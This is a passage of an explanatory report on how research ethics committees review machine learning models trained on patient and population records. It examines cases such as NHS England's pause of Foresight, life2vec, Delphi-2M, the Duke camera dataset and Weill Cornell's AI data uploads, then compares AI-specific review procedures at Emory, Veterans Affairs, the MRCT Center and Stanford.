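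Software might supply some of the missing expertise. WHO expects that some committee members already use commercial chatbots. A language model could check whether an application is complete, summarize a long protocol, or look up how the committee handled similar projects. It could also make decisions more consistent, which the Veterans Affairs study suggests is badly needed.

WHO cites one test of using language models for ethics review, in which Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan tried four general-purpose models. With suitable prompts, the models gave appropriate information about informed consent. They did less well at judging whether a placebo group was suitable, spotting potential risks to participants and suggesting how to reduce them. This is disappointing, because committees need more help with risks than with consent forms. But the models weren't designed for ethics review, and AI has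 improved so quickly that current models would probably do better. Because the test involved placebo groups, it also provides little evidence of how well a model would review a training project.

WHO worries that committee members might trust a model's answer over their own judgement, or reveal confidential research by typing it into a commercial service. A model can also invent facts. Applicants could also use a chatbot to find the phrases in a draft that raise concern, then reword them without changing the project. To guard against this, committees would have to ask for evidence as well as a written description, such as test results or the contract with a company.

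For now, such a tool may be best used to suggest questions, with members deciding which ones to ask. In the voice study, a model might have flagged the small sample or the missing comparison group, and a false alarm would have taken the committee a few minutes to dismiss. Letting a model approve projects would be much riskier, because any problem it missed might go unnoticed.

### What better reviewers still could not know

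Some of the committee failures in these studies come from gaps in members' knowledge, which training could correct. A better-informed committee would be less likely to accept that a voice recording is anonymous, or to treat a predictive model as purely a privacy matter. Other failures come from a lack of money or staff. The Tanzanian committees would still struggle to follow up approved projects even if all their members were trained in computer science.

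Expertise is also of limited use before there is a model to test. If a committee of excellent machine learning researchers had reviewed Curiosity, Epic's model for forecasting illness, before training began, they could have predicted that it might do worse for children, but they could not have known how much worse or for which illnesses. An AI assistant could not have found the answer in the application either.

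The committee could have asked the developers to measure the model's performance in children and report back before releasing it. Training can help committees foresee such problems, but the committee would also have had to make a second decision after seeing the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reviews projects at several stages, so repeated review is possible outside companies. Most committees would need more staff to do it regularly, and American boards would also have to do more than the Common Rule requires once a project consists only of data analysis.

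A company may know how often its model makes mistakes, or which patients are missing from its data, and prefer not to tell the committee. WHO wants developers to disclose such information. A committee can press for it by withholding approval, but however well trained its members are, it has no such leverage over a company that doesn't need approval.

Other problems emerge only when people use the model. Doctors may start to trust its forecasts too much, or a hospital may use it for patients unlike those in the training data. A committee could learn of this only if someone monitored the model's use and reported back, but the committees in these studies could rarely monitor even the research they had approved.

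## Cases of models trained on population data

Because committees rarely follow up on the projects they approve, most public information about these projects comes from doctors, journalists, campaigners and hospital privacy offices. The best-documented case is Foresight, a model that British researchers trained on the health records of almost everyone in England. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, paused the project in 2025, about a month after announcing it.

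### What Foresight had permission to do

Foresight began as a smaller project. *Foresight* (2022) describes a version trained on hospital records, including clinicians' written notes. Five clinicians checked its forecasts for 34 invented patients and judged 97% of the top predicted disorders relevant. Even at this stage, the ethics approval the researchers cited covered a database of psychiatric records, not a plan to build a forecasting model.

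Researchers at University College London and King's College London then trained a national version in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a platform where approved researchers can analyse records without taking them away. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, they used de-identified data on about 57 million people, covering more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. A developer's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), list about 8 billion events from eight datasets. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model.

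Like Curiosity, Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's history, but its developers had permission to use the data only for COVID-19 research. This limit mattered especially for records from family doctors (GPs), which give the fullest account of most patients' health, because the NHS had collected them for pandemic research.

In May 2025, the team publicised much broader hopes of forecasting heart attacks, exposing health inequalities and helping hospitals plan. The Science Media Centre's *Foresight AI*, a summary of the press briefing, leaves out the COVID-19 limit. The limit was easy to miss but public, since Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported it on 8 May, three weeks before the doctors complained. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a long attack on the project's leadership by a medical privacy campaign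 group, is therefore not quite right to allege that the caveat appeared only after the scandal broke.

It is also unclear what the limit ruled out. In a passage that medConfidential quotes from their August 2026 preprint about the project, the researchers say they tested predictions of "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes". An indirect outcome could be a heart attack in someone who avoided hospital during the pandemic. To measure such effects, a model has to learn how heart disease normally develops, so training it on other illnesses might well count as COVID-19 research.

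But the developers trained Foresight to predict every kind of event in the data, and NHS England's case study lists uses beyond COVID-19 among the team's next steps. This suggests that they were building a general tool and that COVID-19 was its first use. Someone had to decide whether permission to study one disease allowed them to build such a tool. A conventional study rarely raises this question, because the analysis ends when the researchers have their answer and leaves nothing to use on another disease.

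### Who approved it

Foresight was part of a consortium that the British Heart Foundation (BHF) Data Science Centre brought together to study COVID-19 and heart disease. The centre is part of Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a national research institute. Papers from the consortium routinely cite a 2020 approval from an NHS ethics committee in north-east England. The approval covers the whole research programme, and nothing in the public record shows that the committee considered Foresight itself.

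The programme covers very different kinds of work. In August 2026 the consortium published *Time trends in stroke incidence and modifiable risk factor prevalence in England*, which counted 643,885 first strokes between 2018 and 2024 and found that strokes had become more common in people under 55. A committee that has approved the use of linked records for research like this has little reason to review each new count, because the result is a set of rates that contains no patient's history. Foresight's result is a model that may retain traces of individual histories and that others could put to new uses. A committee that approved the programme in 2020 is unlikely to have considered such a model.

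Other bodies did check parts of the arrangement. NHS England told Digital Health News (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025) that the project ran under a data sharing agreement with the consortium, which a GP advisory group had reviewed. Because the agreement was with the consortium, the group could have reviewed it without knowing that anyone planned to train a generative model. In their press release (NIHR UCLH BRC, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*), the researchers credit the BHF centre with getting them access through "rigorous approval processes" that involved members of the public.

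General approval for a database can work if someone else examines each project. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a British database of anonymized GP records, has ethics approval for research in general. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that the database's own reviewers then checked that its prediction study would benefit patients and public health. Foresight also had a second stage of review, but critics dispute how independent it was.

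medConfidential argues that HDR UK in effect approved its own project. It points out that the preprint credits one of its authors, then a senior HDR UK scientist, with having "coordinated approvals for and access to data". The group takes this to mean that the scientist approved the project alone. The quoted words don't go that far, because someone can coordinate approvals that other people give. But a co-author who handles a project's approvals has a conflict of interest, and the public would have more reason to trust the process if HDR UK published the project's application and the reasons for approving it.

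### The doctors' objection and the pause

According to the developer's slides, the team received an email on 29 May 2025 from a joint committee on GP computing run by the British Medical Association (the doctors' union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners. The committee said it had not known that anyone was using GP data collected for COVID-19 research to train Foresight. It asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator.

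The doctors questioned whether the permission to use patient data covered Foresight. They were not complaining that it made bad predictions or had leaked anyone's history. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, explained that GPs are legally responsible for their patients' data and wanted to be sure that nobody was using it "beyond its scope". A reader who commented on the article saw the doctors as monopolists protecting their control of the records. The doctors did have an interest in keeping that control, but their question was still fair.

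NHS England agreed to the pause within a week, while its own data protection officer reviewed whether the project complied with privacy law. On its case study page, last edited in July 2025, NHS England says the project is paused but gives no findings from the review.

The main source for the Information Commissioner's conclusions is medConfidential, which briefed the regulator and believes that the report is not public. By its account, HDR UK said that it had made no decisions about access to the data. The regulator found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was legally responsible, and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. If that account is right, the regulator did not uphold the doctors' main suspicion.

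medConfidential thinks the preprint undermines HDR UK's defence, because it tells anyone who wants access to the data to email the BHF centre first. This is weak evidence. An organisation can handle enquiries on behalf of whoever makes the decision.

The group's more serious point is that Foresight was left out of a review of the consortium's other projects. After the scandal, NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data looked at projects that the consortium had previously approved for itself. According to medConfidential, most needed improvement to meet the standard. The advisers wanted published results to serve COVID-19 purposes, and told NHS England to make sure that applications were open about any plans to create data models. Foresight's omission may have an innocent explanation, such as the regulator's investigation, but an independent opinion on Foresight would have been more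 useful than one on any of the other projects.

As far as published accounts show, Foresight was still paused in September 2026. medConfidential says the government issued a new direction that year allowing wider use of the GP data, so a future project like Foresight might not be bound by the COVID-19 limit. The new direction does not settle whether the original training was within the rules, and patients who accepted the pandemic collection because of the limit may feel that the government changed the terms afterwards.

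The pause worked because the records and the model were both in an environment that NHS England controls, so it could shut the researchers out without having to trust them to stop. No ethics committee had to act, and there is no evidence that the model harmed a patient. But the researchers had already trained several versions before the pause, including one on the full dataset.

### What to do with a model when its permission is in doubt

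If NHS England had found that the researchers should never have used the records, it could easily have ended their access, but it is less clear what it should have done about the model. According to the developer's slides, Foresight and its predictions must stay in the secure environment, under the same agreement as the data. This is sensible because the team can't get around limits on the records by first training a model on them. It also means a dispute about the data automatically stops work on the model.

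Freezing the model protects patients but does not resolve the dispute, and Foresight has now been frozen for well over a year. When the pause began, the team had produced predictions and overall performance figures but had not yet asked to take any of them out of the environment. medConfidential asks in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) how officials and researchers could have praised the model if nobody outside had seen checked results. They may have been relying on the earlier hospital version, and much of the praise was about potential. Still, NHS England's statement that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits" is stronger than the published evidence for the national model.

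The pause also disadvantages patients, because nobody is finding out whether Foresight can spot people at risk of a stroke or whether it works badly for some ethnic groups. If it does have that flaw, the next team may repeat it. NHS England could allow a limited evaluation inside the environment, but doctors who think the training was improper might object that this rewards the people who did it.

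Removing particular patients is impractical. ZME Science reports that the training data excluded people who had refused to share their GP records, but that this choice did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries. To remove someone after training, researchers can retrain the model without that person's data, which is expensive if requests keep coming in, or try to remove the data's influence from the existing model, which is hard to verify.

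A regulator can also order developers to delete the whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. The threat of deletion gives developers a strong reason to get permission first, since they could lose the product as well as the data. Deletion may be too harsh for a research model if the breach was minor or the rules were unclear, as they arguably were for Foresight.

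For European privacy regulators, the answer depends on what the model contains. They said in their December 2024 advice, which also dealt with anonymity, that a regulator may order the deletion of a model trained on unlawfully processed data. But if the finished model is truly anonymous, the original breach should not normally affect its later use. Britain is no longer bound by such advice. The approach makes sense as privacy law because an anonymous model exposes nobody, but it would give little comfort to a patient who agreed to COVID-19 research and objects to the new purpose. It also depends on tests for leaks, and the audits of medical models show that these tests can rule out only the attacks that someone has tried.

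medConfidential would let researchers take knowledge out of the environment but not the model. Under this plan, a team could use Foresight to discover that a treatment works better for some patients, have the finding checked and publish it, while the model stayed where it was. That would suit research on populations. It would not work for a hospital that wanted a forecast for the patient in front of the doctor, unless the hospital could send the patient's record into the environment and get an answer back. The Foresight team has hopes of that second kind, so the plan would stop it from doing much of what it wants to do.

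It would be better to settle before training starts what will happen to the model if the permission turns out to be invalid, who would decide, and how long a freeze could last. A committee or data holder could ask these questions without any knowledge of machine learning. In Foresight's case, the answers would have been useful within a month of the launch.

### Two models with Danish records

Before Foresight, another model had covered almost a whole country. In 2023, Savcisens and colleagues presented life2vec in *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives*. They had access to Danish registers recording the illnesses, jobs, incomes and addresses of about six million people. The model estimated whether people aged 35 to 65 would survive the next four years and predicted some aspects of personality.

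The Danish register data came through Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, which lets approved institutions work with de-identified records on its servers. Danish law did not require an ethics committee to review a study that used only register data. Such research relies on the data protection act, which restricts what researchers do with the records but leaves them to judge the dangers of the predictions.

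The life2vec researchers exercised some judgement. They have said on the project's website that the model is not available to the public or to companies. Tina Eliassi-Rad, a co-author, said that nobody should use it to make predictions about real people, and Sune Lehmann, who led the project, said that insurers should not use it. The team has also warned against other people's websites that falsely offer life2vec forecasts of when a visitor will die. An ethics committee would probably have asked for similar limits on the model's use, but the same law would not have required a less careful team to explain its plans to a committee.

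Delphi-2M, the disease-forecasting model from the first section, relied more conventionally on the consent of the roughly 400,000 UK Biobank participants in its training data. An NHS ethics committee in north-west England approved UK Biobank as a resource, and researchers with access can generally rely on that approval instead of seeking their own. So the committee had considered the collection and its consent arrangements, and UK Biobank's staff decided which projects could use the data. As with Foresight, the ethics approval does not show that any committee assessed the model.

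The developers tested Delphi-2M on the records of 1.9 million Danes without changing its parameters, so they could take the finished model to the Danish data without moving the British participants' records. This is a good way to test a model abroad without pooling data. But if the model retained information about a British participant, that information would have gone with it.

Consent does not keep data secure. medConfidential says that many copies of UK Biobank data have turned up online, and that the supposedly safe platform let researchers download the entire dataset. These accusations are about the database, not Delphi-2M. If they are right, the volunteers, who chose to join, were in some ways less well protected than the 57 million people in Foresight, whom nobody asked. Control over where the data can go may matter more than consent to someone worried that an employer will see their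 medical history, even though people tend to treat consent as the higher standard.

### When researchers go beyond their permission

The argument in these three cases is about what the approval covered. At Duke University in North Carolina, a board approved a specific protocol, but the researchers did not follow it.

In 2014 computer scientists at Duke University filmed more than 2,000 people on campus with eight cameras, to improve software that follows a person from one camera to the next. According to the university's account, reported in 2019 by the student newspaper, *The Chronicle*, its ethics review board had approved filming in a defined indoor area and sharing the data on request. The researchers instead filmed outdoors and put the footage on a public website, where anyone could download it.

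Adam Harvey, an artist who studies surveillance, and the programmer Jules LaPlace traced who was using the Duke dataset. They found it in research by Chinese surveillance companies and a Chinese military university. The *Financial Times* reported on the wider trade in such images. Carlo Tomasi, who had led the Duke project, took the dataset down and apologised, but Peng, Mathur and Narayanan reported in 2021 that researchers were still using copies and altered versions.

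The Duke board seems to have understood the main risk. Its conditions would have kept most passers-by out of the footage and allowed someone to refuse requests for it. Reviewing requests might not have kept the data from the companies, since a request from a computer vision laboratory would have looked routine in 2016, but it would have left a list of recipients whom Duke could have asked to delete their copies. The board's failure was apparently not finding out for about three years that a public website contradicted its protocol, which a single web search would have shown.

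Later users had even less reason to consult a board. The footage had become public through a breach of the protocol, but an American team that downloaded it could in good faith claim the Common Rule's exemption for public information without asking how the footage was released.

Researchers can also go beyond what they have permission to do in a few days, without publishing anything. In November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school in New York, disclosed that people doing radiology research had put patients' information into AI tools. Stempniak (2026) reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that they did this without the patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies. The information included diagnoses, treatment plans, dates and medical record numbers, but not names or addresses. It was still not anonymous,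 because HIPAA lists record numbers as identifiers.

The Taiwanese news report *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026) dates the uploads to between 10 and 20 June. Weill Cornell discovered them on 6 September and published its notice on 5 November, 60 days later, the longest HIPAA normally allows for telling patients about a breach. Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training. It said it had found no sign that anyone had misused the information.

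It is unclear whether an ethics board had approved the study, or whether the tools kept the data to train other models. The case therefore can't show that a board made a bad decision, but it does show how little a board's approval can control what researchers do with data. A board might have approved a sound plan to analyse scans on the hospital's own computers, and a researcher could still have pasted the records into an outside service. The institution didn't notice for about eleven weeks, and by then it could only ask for the data to be deleted.

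Hospitals have had the same problem with staff who were not necessarily doing research. Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*, reported one such incident in October. 葉 cites survey figures from *The HIPAA Journal* in which 40% of hospital staff said they had seen colleagues use unauthorized AI tools, and 20% admitted using them. If those figures are roughly right, a board reviewing a study should ask which tools the researchers actually use every day and whether the hospital blocks the others. Technical limits of that kind made it possible to stop Foresight.

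### How the cases did on the four tests

| Case | Did it reach an ethics committee? | Could the committee weigh the harms? | Could it judge them? | Could it change what happened? | Who raised the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The wider programme did; no public sign that the model did | Yes in principle, but British committees focus on participants | Unknown | It played no visible part; NHS England stopped the work | GPs' representatives |
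| life2vec | The register study did not have to | No committee | No committee | No; Statistics Denmark controls access | Nobody outside; the researchers warned about misuse |
| Delphi-2M | UK Biobank did; the Danish test did not have to | For the UK Biobank collection | Unknown for the model | UK Biobank and the Danish register holders control access to data | Nobody, about the model |
| Duke video dataset | Yes | Privacy, yes; later surveillance, doubtful under the Common Rule | Apparently, for privacy | It set good limits but did not enforce them | An artist, a programmer and journalists |
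| Weill Cornell | Unclear | Privacy, yes, if it saw the study | Unknown | Not in time; the institution suspended the research | Not disclosed |

Foresight and Delphi-2M would both pass the first test if approval for the database or programme were enough. Such approval should count for something, since a committee has at least considered how researchers will protect the records. But the harms specific to a model, such as leaks from its parameters or bad forecasts for some patients, depend on choices the developers make later. No committee is known to have reviewed either model for those harms.

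The problem in the Duke case was different, because the researchers did not keep to the approved protocol. A board that knew more about machine learning would not have prevented this, but a board with one part-time staff member to check approved projects might have done so.

### Why the known cases can mislead

No ethics committee is known to have warned of a problem in any of these cases. This would be likely even if committees often caught problems, because the ones that reach the newspapers are those that a committee missed, never saw or could not stop. When a committee notices a problem in an application, it asks for a change, the researchers make it, and newspapers have nothing to report. When it refuses a project, usually no paper is published.

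Ordinary approvals attract just as little attention. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) describes a model trained on hospital records with the approval of two institutional review boards, and the project has caused no scandal. This could be because the boards reviewed it well, the researchers were careful anyway, or something is wrong that nobody has noticed. Readers can't tell which from the finished paper. Counting every project without a scandal as a success would be as big a mistake as judging committees by the Duke case.

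Some failures are also much easier to discover than others. Outsiders could trace the Duke footage because it was on a public website and other researchers cited it. Weill Cornell had to tell its patients, and the Foresight team announced its model to the national press. If a company had trained a similar model on records it had bought, used it internally and published nothing, outsiders would have had less chance of noticing. The known cases are therefore least informative about private projects, which are also the least likely to go to a committee.

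One case is enough to show that a general approval can be followed by a model nobody had in mind, or that researchers can ignore a board's conditions for years. But these cases can't give a failure rate or show whether committees do more good than harm on average.

To find out how common such failures are, someone would have to sample approved projects rather than study known scandals. An auditor could randomly select training projects that committees approved in, say, 2024, and compare each protocol with the data used, the model produced and the people who now have access to it. The audit should also cover refused and withdrawn applications, to see what the committees prevented. Committees already hold the protocols, so the auditor would mostly need permission to read them and time to visit the researchers.

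## Review procedures designed for machine learning

Some institutions have changed how they review AI projects without knowing how often approved projects go wrong. They had little guidance to draw on. *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review* (Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues, 2020) found 49 guidelines on big data in health research, of which only 16 addressed ethics committees directly. The most common recommendation, in 31 of the documents, was to make sure that people get enough information before they consent. That doesn't help a committee reviewing a project that would use ten million old hospital records without patients' consent.

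Some universities and hospitals review machine learning projects through their existing ethics boards, adding questions about AI and sometimes a specialist to read the answers. Stanford University instead set up a separate panel to consider harm to society, which American boards mostly ignore because, under the Common Rule, they are not supposed to consider long-range effects.

### Adding AI questions to an existing board

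Emory University in Atlanta has one of the more detailed procedures. Huang (2026), in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, explains it to researchers. Huang is a radiology professor who has reviewed studies for Emory's board since 2016, and the presentation is a reviewer's account, not official policy. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers submit their protocol with a form about AI and machine learning. The form separates conventional machine learning from "advanced AI", which goes on to the next step.
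2. The study goes through a screening for risks specific to AI. Such a risk concerns the board only if it affects participants and could change what the board requires or decides.
3. If the screening finds a serious concern that needs specialist judgement, an AI expert reviews the study.
4. The expert comments on that concern, and the board makes the decision.

An expert will usually review a study in which a chatbot talks to participants without a script, AI influences their treatment or eligibility, or AI can act on its own in ways that might affect them or expose their data. An expert will also usually review a plan to distribute a model trained on identifiable information if the model might disclose something about a participant. Huang sees no need for an expert when a fixed model analyses old, de-identified data.

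One of Huang's examples resembles the hospital projects discussed earlier. A team fine-tunes a language model on identifiable clinical notes to predict who will develop Alzheimer's disease. In a complete application, the team would explain that the notes stay on a university-controlled server and that it will remove them from the training workspace afterwards. Only the researchers would see the risk scores. The team would not distribute the model, and would check it for memorized patient information before any reuse. These commitments settle much of what NHS England had to work out for Foresight after training.

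Emory also asks whether an outside service will process the data and whether the university has approved that service for identifiable information. These questions might at least have made the researchers at Weill Cornell think before they put patients' details into AI tools.

The procedure gives the board better technical advice, but it does not widen the board's concerns much. Huang regards a model's errors as mainly a scientific matter if its outputs don't affect participants. In the earlier example of a model that predicts alcohol dependence from named clinic records, an Emory expert would probably ask whether posting the model online could expose a patient. The expert would have no reason to ask about an employer who uses it to reject job applicants, because the applicants are not participants.

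Emory's extra steps also apply only to studies that reach the board. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from Marymount University in Virginia, now requires review by the university's board for any research that uses either technology, even if it involves no human subjects. Most projects may be exempt, but someone at the board has to look at them first.

This closes a large gap, since a lab can no longer avoid the board by using de-identified records or public posts. It is less clear what the board should do with such a project. The short public notice contains no questions about training data, model retention or later use, and refers researchers to the board's manual. The Common Rule is not much help either, because its criteria concern risks to human subjects and these projects have no human subjects.

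Read literally, the rule also covers a historian who uses AI to transcribe old letters. A board that has to process many such applications will have less time for the ones that matter. A better rule would require review when a project trains or fine-tunes a model on data about people.

### What the questions cover

*Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* (Makridis, Boese and colleagues, 2023) also offers eight questions for a board to add to its application form. The researchers work for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the country's largest integrated health system.

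Several of their questions concern the training data. Applicants must list their sources and explain how they chose the sample, how it represents the people the algorithm is meant to affect, and what they will do about statistical bias. They must also state what the AI will decide, and whether it will inform a human decision, decide under human oversight or act alone. If the team hopes to profit from an algorithm developed with veterans' data, it must describe what it will give veterans in return. Ordinary consent forms rarely cover that issue, and a committee can discuss it without technical knowledge.

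The *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) is a longer toolkit from the MRCT Center, a clinical trials research centre at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, and WCG, a company that runs commercial review boards. Their task force included staff from universities, hospitals, drug companies, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. The framework starts with a decision tree of seven questions: whether the project is research, whether it involves human participants, what the AI is for, what is known about the algorithm, whether the researchers have analysed its risks, whether the study is exempt, and whether the study poses more than minimal risk.

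The toolkit then lists questions for the board to ask at each stage of development. During "discovery", when researchers build the algorithm, the board asks where the data came from and on what terms. During "translation", it asks how the researchers will measure accuracy and deal with bias. During "deployment", when the AI can affect participants, it asks who checks the outputs and whether the algorithm will keep changing.

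| Procedure | Training data | Keeping the model | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emory | What enters the system, whether it is identifiable and where the processing happens | Whether the team will keep the model's parameters and whether they could reveal a participant's information | Who gets the outputs, whether the team will share the model, and which future work needs a new application or amendment |
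| Veterans Affairs | Sources, sampling, bias and fit with the people the tool should serve | No direct question; asks how the team will protect veterans' data after the research | Commercial profit, benefits to veterans and the decisions the AI will make |
| MRCT Center | Origin, original consent, and whether someone could link the records to a person | Whether participants know that researchers may keep their data for future algorithms after they withdraw | The intended use, whether consent covers future AI development, and when changes to the model need another review |

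All three sets go well beyond asking whether the data contain names. The MRCT Center suggests that boards ask whether data are "linkable" to a person as well as whether they are legally identifiable. It also suggests they consider whether a new use is a reasonable extension of the one people originally agreed to. British doctors asked a very similar question about Foresight.

The guidance differs on what happens when a participant withdraws. The toolkit tells boards that data in an algorithm "cannot be removed". This is too absolute, because a team with enough money and the remaining data can retrain the model without that person's records. Huang's better advice is to explain what the team can delete and not to promise retraining unless it is feasible.

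The toolkit's main weakness is that its decision tree stops if a project involves no human participants as the Common Rule defines them, because the board generally need not review such a project. A reviewer who concludes that someone might link de-identified records to patients could therefore still have no authority over the project. Even the discovery questions, which suit model training best, would often go unused.

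### What happened at Veterans Affairs

Of these question sets, only the one from Veterans Affairs has a published pilot. The department tried it in Washington, Kansas City, Tampa and Long Beach. Makridis and colleagues describe one study in detail, which compared a company's blood test for lung cancer with a conventional biopsy.

The names of the company and the project both included "AI", but the protocol did not say whether machine learning had been used to develop the test, or whether the company would apply machine learning to patients' scans to create a new product. The local board assumed that AI was involved and asked the company to answer the extra questions. After several rounds of messages, the board learned that the company had no AI product or technology. The company withdrew the study from that site and tried another, where the project also eventually closed.

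The researchers reasonably count this as a success, because the questions revealed that the company could not describe its own study clearly. But the study contained no AI, so the case cannot show that the AI questions catch a biased or leaky model. It does show that persistent questioning can reveal a vague protocol, though a board could perhaps have done the same by asking what the test was and how it worked.

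The other evidence is limited. In Kansas City, the board used the new questions to review four of its seven AI-related studies. One reviewer said the module "has helped us ask the right questions", and investigators had not objected. The researchers conclude that the questions speed up reviews, but they give no review times and do not compare the board's decisions with and without the questions. They also designed the questions and work for the department that tested them.

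### Stanford's panel for harms to society

Stanford created its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to examine risks that its institutional review board would not consider. Its faculty chairs come from computer science, political science, biomedical ethics and philosophy. The review first covered grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

Applicants for these grants must submit a short statement with their proposal. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, they describe the most important risks to society, to groups within it and to other societies. They then set out the principles they will follow to reduce those risks and explain how the research design applies those principles. A template helps applicants who have never studied ethics. Its questions include whose interests the project leaves out and what could go wrong if the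 tool malfunctions.

HAI first judges the scientific merit of the proposals and sends the panel only those it wants to fund, so the panel doesn't review projects that will not happen. In 2021–22 the panel had two staff members and seven faculty members, who came from communication, sociology, computer science, management science and engineering, philosophy, history and biomedical ethics. Everyone listed worked at Stanford, so the panel lacked the outside member that an American ethics board must have.

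The panel spends one to two weeks exchanging comments with the researchers. It can suggest risks they have missed, ask for details, or propose other precautions and people to consult. The researchers answer in writing, and their answers and any new commitments become part of the statement.

Stanford HAI (2024), in a letter to the National Science Foundation from scholars connected with the scheme, illustrates the process with an AI tool that helps doctors make decisions. The researchers recognise that doctors might rely on it too much, and promise to design it for "augmenting, not replacing" the doctor's judgement. The panel might reply that this is too vague and ask which features would achieve it. It might add that patients with complicated illnesses have the most to lose if doctors stop thinking for themselves.

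The review has influence because HAI does not release the grant until the researchers complete it. Margaret Levi, one of the founders, called the review "more of a collaborative than a compliance model" in Stanford University's *Q&A*. If the panel still thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, it tells the researchers why and informs the funder. It is not clear whether HAI has ever withheld money as a result.

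The European Union also attaches ethics review to its grants. But under Horizon 2020, the programme before Horizon Europe, applicants had to submit an ethics annex only if they declared an issue on a checklist they filled in themselves, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Stanford asks every applicant to write a statement, including those who believe their project raises no ethical issues.

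Stanford's panel would handle the alcohol model very differently from Emory's board. It would require the researchers to discuss employers and insurers before they received funding, and it could press them to restrict who can download the model. It could do this even if the records contained no names, because its remit does not depend on the definition of a human subject.

### What the first year showed

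In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent 16 (39%) back to the researchers for further discussion. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, research plans that did not include the people affected, unrepresentative data, and dual use, meaning that someone could use helpful research to cause harm.

The founders then surveyed and interviewed researchers who had been through the process. Every respondent was willing to submit future projects, and 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their research. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure, which implies only about 26 responses. The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, reports that the share was 67% among those whose proposals the panel had sent back.

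These are encouraging results for a new procedure, since researchers often resent ethics review. But willingness to return is weak evidence of approval, because refusing would mean giving up HAI's money. Respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise a scheme that their funder supports. "Influenced the design" could describe anything from rebuilding a dataset to adding a sentence about fairness.

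The evaluation also had no comparison group. Researchers often revise their plans between applying for a grant and starting work, and some of these teams would have spotted the same problems without a panel. The founders did not follow the projects to see whether the finished models treated people more fairly or whether anyone misused them. Researchers can sincerely commit to testing a model on minority patients and then run out of time. Published descriptions of the scheme do not mention anyone checking, after the money is released, whether the researchers kept their commitments.

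Stanford is also an unusually easy place to run such a panel. It is rich, it has an ethics centre and experts in most relevant subjects, and outside grants helped pay for the scheme. The Tanzanian committees that lacked the money to meet regularly would struggle to set up a second panel.

The most persuasive evidence may be the case of a team that wanted to build software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While writing the statement, the researchers used the template's examples and realised that someone could use the software to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel thought this was not enough. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and came back for more help, although nobody required them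 to.

The review affected what those researchers did and led the panel to write a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. But the letter contains no account of what happened to the software, so readers can't tell whether the extra work made it safer.

### What has happened since

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, covering more than $67 million in research funding. Staff record which risks come up in each proposal and in the panel's comments. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, the worsening of existing inequalities in 60% and loss of privacy in 45%.

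These percentages show what people at Stanford worry about, not how often harm occurs. They also combine the risks researchers named with the ones the panel added. A count of serious risks that only the panel noticed would better show whether researchers need a panel or just a good template.

The review has spread within the university. The Stanford Daily reports that researchers have asked the panel to review projects outside the grant process, and that its staff began expanding it into other areas of engineering and technology. Students on one computer science course go through a mock review. Neither the newspaper nor Stanford HAI names another university that has adopted the scheme. Others may have, but the team would have had good reason to mention them in a letter urging a national funder to learn from its experience.

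### A study that would settle more

A better study would start with projects that funders at several universities had already agreed to support. Every team would write a statement, and the organisers would randomly choose half of them to discuss it with a panel. Two years later, assessors who did not know which teams had met a panel would check, for example, whether each team had tested its model on the people most at risk and whether it had restricted the model's release as promised. The study should also record how long the reviews took.

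Suppose 30% of teams would run those tests without a panel and 50% would with one. The study would need about 190 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Stanford's panel had reviewed only about 160 by late 2024, so several universities would have to take part. The study would measure precautions rather than harm, which might take many more years to appear, but it would still be much better than asking researchers whether they found the process useful.

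### Proposals for wider reform

Stanford kept its existing board unchanged, but *Ethics review of big data research* (Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues, 2021) proposes changing ethics committees, starting with what they review. New rules would require committees to consider research on anonymized data and partnerships between public bodies and companies. Projects with similar risks would face the same review regardless of who funded them.

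One of their examples is the NHS's decision in 2015 to share identifiable patient records with Google DeepMind without consent or ethics review. They describe the transfer as legal, but in 2017 the Information Commissioner found that the hospital trust involved had broken data protection law. The case still supports their argument because a committee could have raised the problem beforehand.

They would also have committees assess effects on society and review projects again at later stages. After a study ended, a committee might decide whether the researchers could release their findings. That power would invite the censorship that critics of American boards fear. The proposal is easier to defend if it applies only to the release of a trained model, when the committee could examine bias and leak tests that did not exist when the project began.

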